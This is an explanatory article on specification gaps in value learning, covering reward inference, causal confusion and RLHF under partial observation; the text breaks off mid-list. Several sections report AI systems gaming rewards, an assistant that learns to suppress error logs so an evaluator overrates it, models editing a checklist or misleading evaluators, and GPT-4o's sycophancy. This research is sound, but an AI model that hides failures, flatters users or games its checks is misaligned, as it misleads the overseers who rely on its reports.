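# Specification gaps in value learning: when a learned objective leaves out something people care about

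## What is a specification gap, and what does value learning take for granted?

Value learning is a family of methods in artificial intelligence (AI) in which a system infers an objective from what people do, instead of following one that a programmer wrote. The evidence can be a task someone performs, a push on a robot's arm, a choice between two outcomes or a statement in words. A specification gap is something a person cares about that the learned objective ignores or weighs wrongly, either because the system could not represent it or because nobody showed it properly. For example, a robot that holds a coffee cup upright but swings it past people's faces may have learned an objective that includes keeping the cup upright but not keeping it away from people.

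### From written objectives to learned ones

The worry is older than value learning and began with objectives that people wrote by hand. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Wiener (1960) imagined a machine that learns to fight wars by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game do not match what a country wants, the machine may win by those rules while the country loses everything it cares about, including its survival. He thought that if a machine acts too fast for anyone to step in, people had better be sure beforehand that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

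The computer scientist Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, stated the point more exactly. Suppose a system can affect n variables and its objective depends on only k of them. Optimising that objective will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, and if people care about one of those, the outcome may be very bad. This happens because the system will give up any amount of a variable that has no weight in the objective for the smallest gain in one that does. According to an Alignment Forum post, *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, the claim holds when a system maximises something and so drives it to values that would not come up naturally, but is less obvious when the variables need only reach some plausible level (though the post's title counts one such modest-looking goal as dangerous). Russell's claim was a rule of thumb, and a theorem with stated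 conditions came later.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) brought the same idea to machine learning under the name "negative side effects". Its example is a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room with a vase of water in the way. The robot will probably knock the vase over, because an objective that mentions only the box implicitly gives the vase no weight. The designer can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but the robot could also damage electrical sockets and walls, and it may not be feasible to list everything. The paper also argues that side effects will tend to be bad rather than neutral, because the existing state of a room partly reflects what people want and disruptions move the room away from that state.

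Learning the objective seems to avoid the problem of having to list every requirement. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) point out that people often find it easier to judge whether an outcome is right than to specify what would make it right. Their example is stacking a red Lego block on a blue one. A designer has to specify that the red block's bottom face is high off the floor, that its top face is above its bottom face, and that it lines up with the blue block, and can easily forget one of these conditions. Someone who looks at the blocks can tell at once whether the task is done.

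### Demonstrations, corrections and comparisons

Value learning relies mostly on three kinds of human input. In a demonstration, a person performs the task, for instance by guiding a robot's arm through it. In a correction, the person pushes the robot off its planned path while it is moving. In a comparison, the person picks the better of two possible behaviours.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that all of these and several others can be described as a person picking an option from a set, where the pick is roughly the best one by that person's own standards. With a comparison, the set is explicit and has two members. With a demonstration, the set is implicit and contains every path the person could have shown. With a correction, it contains every push the person could have given, and the software translates a push into a full path by bending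 the rest of the planned motion smoothly around it. Someone who uses the off switch to stop a robot has also made a choice, picking "whatever it did so far, then nothing" over "what it was about to do". Jeon and colleagues note that implicit sets carry a risk, since the designer has to guess what the person was choosing among and may guess wrong.

Some kinds of input reveal more about the objective than others. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, compared them on a small test problem with five pieces of feedback of each kind. Demonstrations narrowed down the possible objectives the most, because each one is evidence against many alternatives, while a comparison is evidence against only one. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed down the possibilities the most.

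### The standard model

Turning these choices into an objective takes a small amount of mathematics. Write ξ for a trajectory, meaning the robot's whole path from start to finish. A feature is a measurable aspect of a situation or outcome, such as the cup's height above the table, and φ(ξ) is the list of feature values added up along the trajectory. Each feature has a weight, and θ is the list of weights. The reward of a trajectory is the weighted sum

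R(ξ) = θᵀφ(ξ) = θ₁φ₁(ξ) + θ₂φ₂(ξ) + …

and the robot plans trajectories that make R as large as possible. A positive weight on height means the person likes the cup carried high, a negative one that she likes it low, and zero that she does not care. (Some authors minimise a cost instead, which flips the signs, and some write w for θ.)

The robot does not know θ. It has a model of how a person with weights θ would choose:

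P(ξ | θ) = exp(β θᵀφ(ξ)) / Σ exp(β θᵀφ(ξ′))

where the sum runs over every option ξ′ open to the person. Better options are exponentially more likely, but the person can slip. The number β, the rationality coefficient, says how closely her behaviour follows the objective. Take two options whose rewards differ by 1. At β = 0 she picks the better one half the time, which is a coin toss. At β = 1 she picks it about 73% of the time, and at β = 5 more than 99%. Jeon and colleagues justify the formula by deriving it for a person who settles for a choice within some margin of the best, while the model assumes as little else about her as possible. A wider margin gives a lower β.

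Before any feedback arrives the robot has a prior P(θ), a spread of probability over the weights it considers possible. Bayes' rule then gives the updated belief, or posterior:

P(θ | ξ) = P(ξ | θ) P(θ) / Σ P(ξ | θ′) P(θ′)

The learner repeats this step for each new piece of feedback, using the last posterior as the new prior. The full calculation is often intractable, so working systems approximate it or keep only the best-fitting θ. Larian and colleagues still used this model in July 2026 for demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops.

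### The representability assumption

The sum in the denominator of Bayes' rule runs over every θ′ in the hypothesis space, which is the set of all objectives the learner can consider. Value learning takes for granted that this set contains the person's real objective. If it does, the objective is representable (statisticians say "realizable") and feedback can single it out. But dividing by the sum makes the posterior probabilities add up to one across the set even if the real objective is missing from it.

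Suppose the space holds two objectives, "carry the cup low" and "carry the cup high", equally likely at the start. A person's choice has probability 0.02 under the first and 0.005 under the second, so the posterior is 80% for "low" and 20% for "high". If the choice were a hundred times less likely under both objectives, with probabilities 0.0002 and 0.00005, the posterior would be the same, because it depends only on the ratio between the two probabilities. The low raw probabilities are evidence that both objectives explain the choice poorly, but the update discards that evidence.

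*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) points out that existing methods, including those that track uncertainty, assume that one of their hypotheses is correct and use human input only as evidence about which one. The longer journal version, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), makes the same criticism of learning from demonstrations.

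Their robot makes a good running example. An arm carries a cup across a table near a person. Its software measures two features, the height above the table (φ₁) and the angle of the cup (φ₂). It does not measure the distance to the person (φ₃), and she would like the arm to keep away from her. So she pushes it aside, and the push also happens to bring it a little lower. Methods of the time would then revise the weights by a rule which, written for a reward, is

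new θ = old θ + α(φ(ξ_H) − φ(ξ_R))

Here ξ_R is the path the robot had planned, ξ_H is the path after the push, and α sets the step size. The difference in brackets has one entry for each of the robot's two features. The height entry is negative, so the weight on height falls, and the arm travels closer to the table from then on. Nothing in the new objective keeps the arm away from her. The rule follows from assuming that some θ in the space fully explains every push. Bobu and colleagues, who tried the scenario on a real arm with twelve people, present the rule as a special case of a more cautious one.

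Specification gaps can also occur in neural networks that work from raw input instead of a short, hand-made feature list. Such a network can pick up features that nobody named, and its hypothesis space is much larger, but still limited. It cannot weigh the distance to a person if its inputs do not record where the person is, and Bobu and colleagues argue that any model will at some point fail to capture the motive behind some human action. They still recommend richer models, but see a need to handle whatever the richer model has not yet learned.

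In 1960, Wiener described checkers programs that analyzed past games to find which weighting of their given factors was most closely associated with winning. He was impressed that they could beat the people who had programmed them. He also noticed that the "repertory of factors" stayed rigid while the weights changed.

### Missing and underspecified features

Distance to the person is a missing feature for this arm because she cares about it and the hypothesis space doesn't include it. In the notation above, leaving out φ₃ amounts to a prior that puts all its probability on θ₃ = 0. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so every other value of θ₃ keeps a probability of zero, however many times the person pushes the arm. The weight on distance can't change until somebody adds the feature.

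The gap can remain even if the arm has a sensor and φ₃ is on the list. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, describe a user who teaches a robot to carry a mug of coffee and pays little attention to how close it comes to a person. The robot can represent distance, but the teaching gives it little information about how much distance matters. Distance is then an underspecified feature, one that the learner can represent but whose weight the human data do not determine.

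The same three researchers had worked out the mathematics some months before. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, replace the single β with a separate βᵢ for each feature, which stands for how much care the demonstrator gave it:

P(ξ | θ) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁(ξ) + β₂θ₂φ₂(ξ) + β₃θ₃φ₃(ξ))

If β₃ is close to zero, the last term vanishes and every value of θ₃ predicts the same behaviour. The term also vanishes if θ₃ is zero because the person truly does not care about distance. The robot therefore cannot tell from the demonstrations alone whether the person is indifferent to distance or inattentive to it. A learner with one β for everything takes the scattered distances in the demonstrations as a sign that distance is unimportant and settles on a weight near zero with some confidence, which is worse than staying unsure.

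A gap can come from the environment as well as from the person's attention. If she sat in the far corner throughout the lesson, every path the arm could take was about equally far from her. Then φ₃ has the same value for all options, so the factor exp(βθ₃φ₃) appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the choice formula and cancels. However carefully she teaches, θ₃ stays where the prior put it. Larian and colleagues prove more generally that even unlimited feedback in a single environment can leave the reward ambiguous, and that resolving the ambiguity may take a different environment.

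More feedback of the right kind, with attention on the right thing or in a different room, can fix an underspecified feature but not a missing one. In both of their recent robotics papers, Merker and colleagues take the list of candidate features as given and try to identify which ones the human taught badly, so their work doesn't address missing features. An onlooker may not be able to tell the two problems apart, because the cup passes too close either way. For a large neural network, it can also be hard to say whether a feature is absent or just badly taught.

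### Two neighbouring failures

People often confuse specification gaps with specification gaming, which Krakovna and colleagues define as behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In the Lego task, the agent earned reward for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block instead of stacking it. In a boat-racing game, an agent earned points for hitting green blocks along the track, so it circled through the same ones and never finished the race. The cup arm would be gaming its objective if it earned reward each time the cup touched the table and kept tapping the cup up and down to collect more. In the running example, the arm delivers the cup as asked but harms something the objective leaves out, which makes it a specification gap.

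The line between a specification gap and gaming is blurry. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the failure in the Lego task to criteria the designer left out, which is also an omission. Amodei and colleagues put side effects and reward hacking (their name for gaming) in the same class, where the designer has written down the wrong objective. The useful difference is what an overseer, the person responsible for checking what a system has learned, will notice. An agent that exploits a loophole usually leaves the task undone, as an overseer can see by looking at the Lego blocks. An agent whose objective has a gap can still do the task well, so the overseer may not notice the omission. Gaming can also happen with learned objectives. People were training a simulated hand to grasp a ball, and it learned to hover between the ball and the camera so that it only looked as if it were grasping the ball.

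A system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, which researchers now usually call goal misgeneralisation. Amodei and colleagues described a similar class of accidents in 2016, in which the formal objective is right but the training data are insufficient or badly chosen. Their example was a robot that learns to clean offices and then uses the same habits on a factory floor. Suppose the arm's reward does include distance to the person, correctly weighted, but she always sat on the left during training. The arm may learn to keep right instead of keeping away from her, and would then move too close if she sat on the right.

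An overseer can tell this case from a specification gap by scoring the trajectory that went wrong with the objective. If the objective is correct, the trajectory scores badly, and the fault is in what the system learned to do. If the objective has a gap, the near miss scores as well as any other delivery, and only someone already thinking about the distance would notice that the score is wrong.

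## How does a missing value show itself in behaviour?

An overseer rarely has the true objective to check scores against, so she has to judge from the system's behaviour. The signs depend on why the value is missing. A robot that cannot measure its distance from a person fails differently from one that measures it but has learned to give it the wrong weight. If evaluators saw only part of a system's work, the system may not appear to fail at all.

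### Neglect and misdirected learning

The first sign of a missing feature is that the system's behaviour doesn't change when the feature does. The cup arm from the running example moves the same way whether the person sits close by or at the far end of the table, as long as she isn't in its way.

The second symptom appears when she tries to correct the first. The software takes her push as a wish for a lower cup, so the arm now has two faults. If she lifts it back up, the software changes the weight on height again, but the distance stays the same. Bobu and colleagues ran a user study in which, for half the tasks, the software lacked the feature that people had to correct. Afterwards they asked participants to rate statements such as "I had to undo corrections that I gave the robot". An overseer can listen for that complaint, since corrections that keep leading to more corrections suggest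 that the robot is learning about the wrong thing.

Neural networks show the same pair of symptoms. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) simulated a robot that feeds a patient with a spoon. They trained a reward model, a network that learns to score behaviour from human-style judgements, in this case comparisons between pairs of trajectories. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, to find the behaviour that the reward model scored highest. In one version, the reward model received the position of the spoon but no information about the food. The robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food. It succeeded in 4% of trials, compared with 97% when the reward model also received information about the food.

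That is neglect, but the network also learned to reward the wrong things. The comparisons still depended on what happened to the food, which the network could not observe. It fit them by putting extra weight on one of the robot's joint angles and two components of its movement commands, none of which was relevant to the true reward. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time, even though it could not observe the food either. The robot could therefore feed someone without the missing information, but the lack of it made it harder to learn from comparisons what feeding well means.

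### Good test results and bad behaviour

A system with an underspecified feature behaves well as long as the world resembles the training data. Problems start when two features that always occurred together in training occur separately, because the training data did not determine which of them mattered.

Tien and colleagues studied this problem, which they call causal confusion, under favourable conditions. They wrote down a true reward for each of three simulated tasks (reaching a target, feeding a patient and scratching an itch on a person's arm). They used the true reward to label 52,326 pairs of trajectories and trained a reward model on the labels. Then they trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one.

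| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The feeding robot shows how a reward model can be right about nearly every comparison and still lead to bad behaviour. Let d be the spoon's position in centimetres relative to the mouth, positive in front and negative behind. In simplified form, the true reward is −|d|, which is highest at the mouth, where d is zero. Nearly all the training trajectories approached from the front, where −|d| equals −d, and the network learned something closer to −d. But 10 centimetres behind the mouth, the true reward is −10 and the learned reward is +10. So the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head, and sometimes past it.

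In the reaching task, the network mistakenly gave a small positive weight to joint speed, an irrelevant feature, because good states in the training data happened to involve slightly faster movement. This hardly affected comparisons between ordinary movements. But reinforcement learning favours any behaviour that raises the score, and the arm learned to fold up and spin far faster than anything in the data. At that speed, even the small weight added more to the score than reaching the target did.

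Accuracy on held-out comparisons was a poor predictor of bad behaviour, because those comparisons came from the same kind of trajectories as the training data. In some runs, a reward model with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than one with 98.5%. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds helped a lot in the reaching task, but not in the feeding task, where the confusing feature was the spoon's position, which the robot needs.

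Itch scratching is harder to classify. The reward model still failed with more data, a larger network, perfect labels, no irrelevant inputs and every relevant measurement available. Performance rose sharply when Tien and colleagues added one input recording whether the robot had completed a scratch. The network could in principle have computed this feature from the inputs it already had, but it didn't learn to, so for practical purposes the feature was missing.

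The robots were simulated, and the labels came from a formula instead of from people, so the results are limited evidence about any real product. Because a formula made the judgements, they left nothing out except in the versions where the experimenters hid something or added noise, but the learned objectives still had gaps.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) reports that standard reward models working from images still had this problem: they paid too much attention to the colour of a cube, and their accuracy fell on tasks outside the training distribution. The paper proposes collecting a reason along with each preference and training the model so that features unrelated to the reason cannot account for the preference. When the experimenters swapped background colours, a version of this method still predicted 79% of preferences correctly on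 one pushing task and 90% on another. Tien and colleagues' results are a reason to be cautious about prediction accuracy, though a test with swapped colours is harder than the ones their models passed. For language models, *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) names response length and style as features that can similarly affect the learned reward without affecting the response's quality.

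### Good appearances

A system can also lack a value because the people judging it could not see how well it was doing on that value. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the common way of tuning chatbots, people compare outputs, a reward model learns from the comparisons, and the chatbot trains against the reward model. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens when these people see only part of what the system did.

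Write G(ξ) for the true value of a trajectory ξ, and suppose the evaluator sees only some observation of it, such as a log file. She forms a belief about what probably happened and judges by the average value under that belief. Call this apparent value G_obs(ξ). Standard RLHF treats her choices as if she had seen everything, so with enough comparisons it learns G_obs in place of G. Lang and colleagues split the difference between the two into an overestimation error and an underestimation error:

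E⁺(ξ) = max(0, G_obs(ξ) − G(ξ))

E⁻(ξ) = max(0, G(ξ) − G_obs(ξ))

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Let J be a policy's average true value, J_obs its average apparent value, and Ē⁺ and Ē⁻ the average amounts by which the evaluator overestimates and underestimates it. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if both Ē⁺ and J_obs are higher than under some reference policy. It shows *overjustification* if both Ē⁻ and J are lower than under the reference policy, meaning that the evaluator underestimates its work less but the policy does worse work as a result. Neither definition requires the system to intend anything.

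Their main theorem compares a policy that is truly best but not best-looking with one that is best-looking but not truly best. If the same events always produce the same observation, the best-looking policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is a line of arithmetic. The definitions give

J_obs = J + Ē⁺ − Ē⁻

and the best-looking policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so Ē⁺ − Ē⁻ must be larger for it. Either Ē⁺ has gone up, which together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, or Ē⁻ has gone down, which together with the lower J is overjustification.

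"When Your AIs Deceive You" gives the example of an assistant that installs the CUDA software while an evaluator reads the log. The assistant can skip the job, attempt it normally, or attempt it with a command that suppresses error messages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a working installation is worth 10, a failed one −5, a failed one with the error hidden −6, and skipping 0, and that the installation works half the time. A normal attempt is then worth 2.5 on average, and the evaluator values it correctly. An attempt with hidden errors is worth only 2, but if the installation fails, the log is empty and she can't tell a hidden failure from a skipped job. If she thinks a hidden failure is 10% likely, she values an empty log at −0.6, and the policy of hiding errors appears to be worth 4.7. RLHF will therefore teach the assistant to hide errors. She would have to consider a hidden failure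 more than 83% likely before a normal attempt looked better to her.

An evaluator's suspicion can also cause problems. In a second example, a successful installation leaves nothing in the log by default, and a sceptical evaluator assumes that the assistant did nothing. The assistant then learns to print long logs that she would rather not read, a behaviour called overjustification. Lang and colleagues trained simulated agents on both examples. The agents switched behaviour exactly where the theory predicted in the first example, and with four exceptions in the second.

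Lang and colleagues tested a learner that takes into account what the evaluator can see. Given her exact beliefs, it found the best policy in three of four test cases. In the fourth, the feedback was ambiguous. A successful installation looks the same to her whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so no number of comparisons can give the two behaviours different values. This leaves error suppression underspecified, and the assistant may still learn to hide failures.

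These are toy problems with simulated evaluators whose beliefs the experimenters chose. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) consider it unrealistic that people hold probabilities over whole histories of events. They suggest modelling which features people believe are present instead. They also point out that an evaluator can see everything and still misjudge it. For example, someone who reads a complete mathematical proof may not be able to tell whether it is correct.

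In work by Denison and colleagues (2024), a language model edited a file so that a simulated evaluator believed it had completed a checklist. In experiments by Wen and colleagues (2024), language models misled human evaluators, who had limited time or skill to judge answers and programs, into thinking the models had done better than they had. In these cases the evaluator sees nothing wrong, but someone with more access, time or expertise can see the failure.

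### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something similar happened with ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then its underlying model, that made it sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI explained what happened in two postmortems, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and, later the same week, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) called the first "relatively thin" and was much happier with the second.

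OpenAI trains its chat models on a mixture of reward signals. The April update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, as well as changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings can also favour agreeable answers. In its first postmortem, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records a user's reaction to an answer at that moment. It doesn't record whether she later acted on bad advice, which she couldn't have known at the time.

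OpenAI's published guidelines for its models, the Model Spec, explicitly discourage sycophancy, and the company had discussed the risk for some time. But none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and so did the A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version. However, the A/B test relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had been used in training.

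Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They did not mention sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers over these impressions.

After the release, users complained. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites a Bloomberg report about a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, which ChatGPT supplied. OpenAI was monitoring early usage, and by Sunday 27 April it had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

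The causal explanation is OpenAI's own early assessment, and the company hedges it. Neither postmortem includes an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, so outsiders cannot tell how much that signal contributed. The account of the testing is more reliable, since it is an admission against the company's interest. It is also more useful to an overseer, because it shows that the only warning before release came from people who had talked to the model at length and could not yet say what was wrong with it.

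### Wishes that no reward of the assumed form can express

In all the cases so far, some reward function would have captured what people wanted, but that isn't guaranteed. The standard model scores each moment of a trajectory separately by its feature values, then sums the scores. A reward that depends only on the current state and action is called a Markov reward. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks cannot be expressed with any reward of this kind.

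Their simplest interesting example has two states and two actions, and the agent should take each action exactly once. To make it concrete, suppose the cup arm makes two deliveries at a table where one person sits on the left and another on the right. Each delivery has to pass one of them, and it seems fair that the arm should disturb each person once. Let L₁ and R₁ be the rewards for passing on the left or right the first time, and L₂ and R₂ the rewards the second time. The fair plans score

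L₁ + R₂ and R₁ + L₂

and the unfair ones score

L₁ + L₂ and R₁ + R₂.

The two fair plans have the same combined score as the two unfair ones, L₁ + R₁ + L₂ + R₂, so the fair plans can't both score higher than the unfair ones, whatever the numbers are. A designer can reward "left first, then right", but that rules out the equally fair plan of going right first.

Suppose the arm tries to learn this wish from comparisons. The person says that left-then-right is better than left-then-left, which implies R₂ > L₂, and that right-then-left is better than right-then-right, which implies L₂ > R₂. Her other two answers contradict each other in the same way about the first delivery. If she gives each answer equally often, the model of human choice from the previous section fits them best with L₁ = R₁ and L₂ = R₂, so all four plans tie and the arm picks one at random. An overseer would see aimless behaviour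 and a person who seems to contradict herself, although her wish is consistent.

Abel and colleagues tested how often this happens by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in small artificial environments, typically with four states and three actions, and checking whether any Markov reward made exactly those policies optimal. In nearly all settings, some of the sets had no such reward, and the share grew as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. They warn that the trends may be specific to the environments they chose. Random sets of policies are also not much like what people ask for, so the experiment gives little idea of how common the problem is in practice.

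The result depends on what counts as a state, as *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) explains when discussing the proof. If the arm's state includes which side it took last time, an ordinary reward can penalise taking the same side again. Abel and colleagues accept that rewards could depend on history, but the number of possible histories grows so quickly with their length that learning such a reward in general may be unrealistic. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that using several reward numbers instead of one can always characterise a set of deterministic policies. In practice, a reward often can't express a wish because the state lacks a feature. The designer can add "same side as last time" to the state, but only after realising that the person cares about taking turns.

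### Telling a gap from a loophole or a lack of ability

When a system does something bad, the overseer also has to consider that it may be unable to do better. Tien and colleagues ruled this out for a feeding robot by training a second robot on the true reward, and it did the task well. They also scored both robots with the learned reward, which gave the bad policy 277 points and the good one 124. Reinforcement learning had succeeded in finding a policy that scored well on the learned reward, so the fault lay in the reward.

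Outside a simulation nobody has the true reward, but an overseer can have someone demonstrate the task properly and score the demonstration with the learned objective. If the demonstration scores lower than the system's behaviour, the objective is wrong. If the demonstration scores higher, the system has failed to learn or has learned the wrong goal. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a video game where the coin is always on the right during training and agents can learn to run right instead of getting the coin.

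Scores can't distinguish a gap from a loophole, because the bad behaviour scores well in both cases. The previous section's rule of thumb, that gaming tends to leave the task undone while a gap still allows it to be done, works for the cup arm and the Lego blocks. It fails for the feeding robot, which had a badly learned weight and did not feed the patient. Krakovna and colleagues would also count this as specification gaming, because they list poor generalisation by a reward model among its causes. They concede that there is no objective way to separate undesirable solutions from desirable surprises, such as Move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo against Lee Sedol. A strong learning algorithm may find an intricate bad solution that a weaker one would miss, so good behaviour from an early version is weak evidence that its successor will behave well.

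Changing one thing and seeing what happens is often more useful. If the person moves her chair and the robot arm's path stays the same, her distance from the arm probably has no influence on the path. If swapping the colours of two objects changes which trajectory the reward model scores higher, colour has a weight it shouldn't have. If evaluators change their minds after reading the complete record, their original feedback was based on too little of it.

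Some symptoms remain ambiguous even then. Contradictory feedback can come from a careless person, from several people who disagree, or from a consistent preference that the reward cannot represent. Finding that evaluators overestimate a policy doesn't prove that the policy is bad either. Lang and colleagues construct one case where evaluators overestimate the best possible policy, and another where they underestimate a policy that still isn't the best available.

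The GPT-4o update is ambiguous in a similar way. The model probably didn't lack the ability to give balanced answers, since the previous version's answers were more balanced. If a thumbs-up meant "this answer helped me", the model exploited a loophole by earning the reward through flattery instead of help. If it meant "I like this answer", the model delivered what the button measured, but the button left out everything else OpenAI wanted from an answer.

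## Why does the learner not notice that the right objective is missing?

More feedback may not help the learner notice that the right objective is missing, because Bayes' rule only compares the objectives in the hypothesis space with one another. If none of them explains what a person does, evidence against all of them accumulates as she gives more feedback, but the learner usually grows more confident in whichever one fits least badly.

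### The least bad explanation wins

Statisticians call a model misspecified if its possible explanations do not include the true one. A common measure of how far a hypothesis is from the truth is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If p(x) is the true probability of observing x and q(x) is its probability under the hypothesis, the divergence is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln(p(x) / q(x))

where the sum runs over all possible observations. It is zero if the hypothesis gives exactly the true probabilities, and positive otherwise. The unit is the nat, the counterpart of the bit for natural logarithms. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of a hypothesis by q(x) at each observation, so D is the average rate, on a logarithmic scale, at which the hypothesis loses ground to the truth. If the truth isn't among the candidates, the wrong hypotheses still lose ground at different rates, and the slowest loser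 ends up with nearly all the probability.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that when a model is wrong, the posterior ends up confined to a particular set of hypotheses, given enough data and certain conditions. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended this work to very large models. They showed that the posterior concentrates near the hypotheses allowed by the prior that have the smallest KL divergence from the truth, though that divergence can still be large.

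In the earlier cup arm example, the person cares only about her distance from the arm, which the software does not measure. Because of where she sits, 70% of her pushes lower the arm. Suppose the software starts with two equally probable hypotheses. Under A, she wants the arm lower, and each push has an 80% chance of lowering it. Under B, she is indifferent to height, and the chance is 50%.

A push that lowers the arm multiplies the odds in favour of A by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and any other push multiplies them by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The true distribution of pushes diverges from A by 0.028 nats and from B by 0.082, so the log odds move towards A by about 0.054 nats per push on average. After 100 typical pushes, 70 of which lower the arm, the odds are 1.6⁷⁰ × 0.4³⁰, or about 224 to 1, and the software assigns a 99.6% probability to her wanting the arm lower. B is right about height, but it loses because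 it cannot account for pushes that lower the arm for some other reason.

| Pushes | Pushes that lowered the arm | Odds for A over B | Number predicted by A | Shortfall, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 1.7 to 1 | 8, give or take 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 70 | 224 to 1 | 80, give or take 4 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 700 | about 3 × 10²³ to 1 | 800, give or take 13 | 7.9 |

As the learner grows more confident in A, the evidence against A also grows. If A were true, a count of 70 or lower in 100 pushes would come up only about 1% of the time, and 700 or lower in 1,000 would be almost impossible. B fits even worse, since it predicts 50 in 100, give or take 5. Anyone who compared the counts with these predictions would reject both hypotheses. Updating doesn't include that comparison, so a learner has to make it as a separate step, as some methods for detecting gaps do.

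The result also depends on how she happens to be seated. If only 60% of her pushes lowered the arm, the software would settle on B and leave the height alone. At about 66%, the two hypotheses are equally far from the truth, so the odds between them drift at random, and the software spends long periods nearly certain of one or the other. Berk showed that something like this can happen in general, since the surviving set may contain several hypotheses and belief need not settle on any one of them.

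These theorems hold only under certain conditions. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give examples where it isn't enough for the prior to put some weight near the closest hypothesis. The main results also assume independent observations from a fixed source, but someone teaching a robot will change how she pushes as the robot changes. The theorems therefore idealise the cup arm example, though the arithmetic above holds for any sequence with those counts.

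A learner that estimates a weight on a continuous scale can report a 95% credible set, a range that holds 95% of its posterior probability. With a correct model and plenty of data, this range typically contains the true value about 95% of the time. Kleijn and van der Vaart, in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved that this guarantee fails if the model is wrong. The learner's error bars are then unreliable too, which matters for any design that depends on the system's uncertainty to keep it open to correction.

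### A wrong theory of the person

The learner can also infer the wrong objective when the right one is in its hypothesis space, if its model of how people turn objectives into actions is wrong. The standard choice formula treats mistakes as random slips, which average out over many observations, but real mistakes are often systematic and don't average out.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, collected flights from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A learner that assumed they were expert pilots would have reason to infer that the pad was closer to the middle than it really was, and more flights by the same players would strengthen that belief.

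A learner can predict people well and still have the wrong objective. Suppose a student practises scales for 29 evenings and plays in a concert on the 30th. A model in which she enjoys scales correctly predicts 29 of the 30 evenings. A model in which she wants the concert to go well has the right objective, but if it wrongly predicts that she will rest on two evenings, it gets only 28 right. A learner that chooses between the models by accuracy will conclude that she enjoys scales, and might offer her more of them after the concert.

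It is difficult to learn people's habits of choice along with their objectives, because different combinations of the two can produce the same behavior. In the standard formula, the probability of each choice depends on the product βθ, where θ represents the person's objective and β represents how reliably she acts on it. Since (−β)(−θ) = βθ, someone who wants the arm far away and usually acts on that wish behaves exactly like someone who wants it close and just as often does the opposite of what she wants. The learner rules out the second explanation only because its designer required β to be positive.

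Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a much more general version. They describe a person as a reward function plus a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes one line, since the planner can ignore the reward function and always produce that behaviour. Watching the person in more situations doesn't help, because the planner can cover those as well. An assistant can't solve the problem by hedging either. Drawing on an earlier theorem, they note that whatever the assistant does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

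One would like to reply that such planners are silly and that a learner should prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann test this by measuring the complexity of an explanation as the length of the shortest program that produces it. Three silly explanations turn out to be about as short as any can be:

- The person wants nothing and just behaves as she does.
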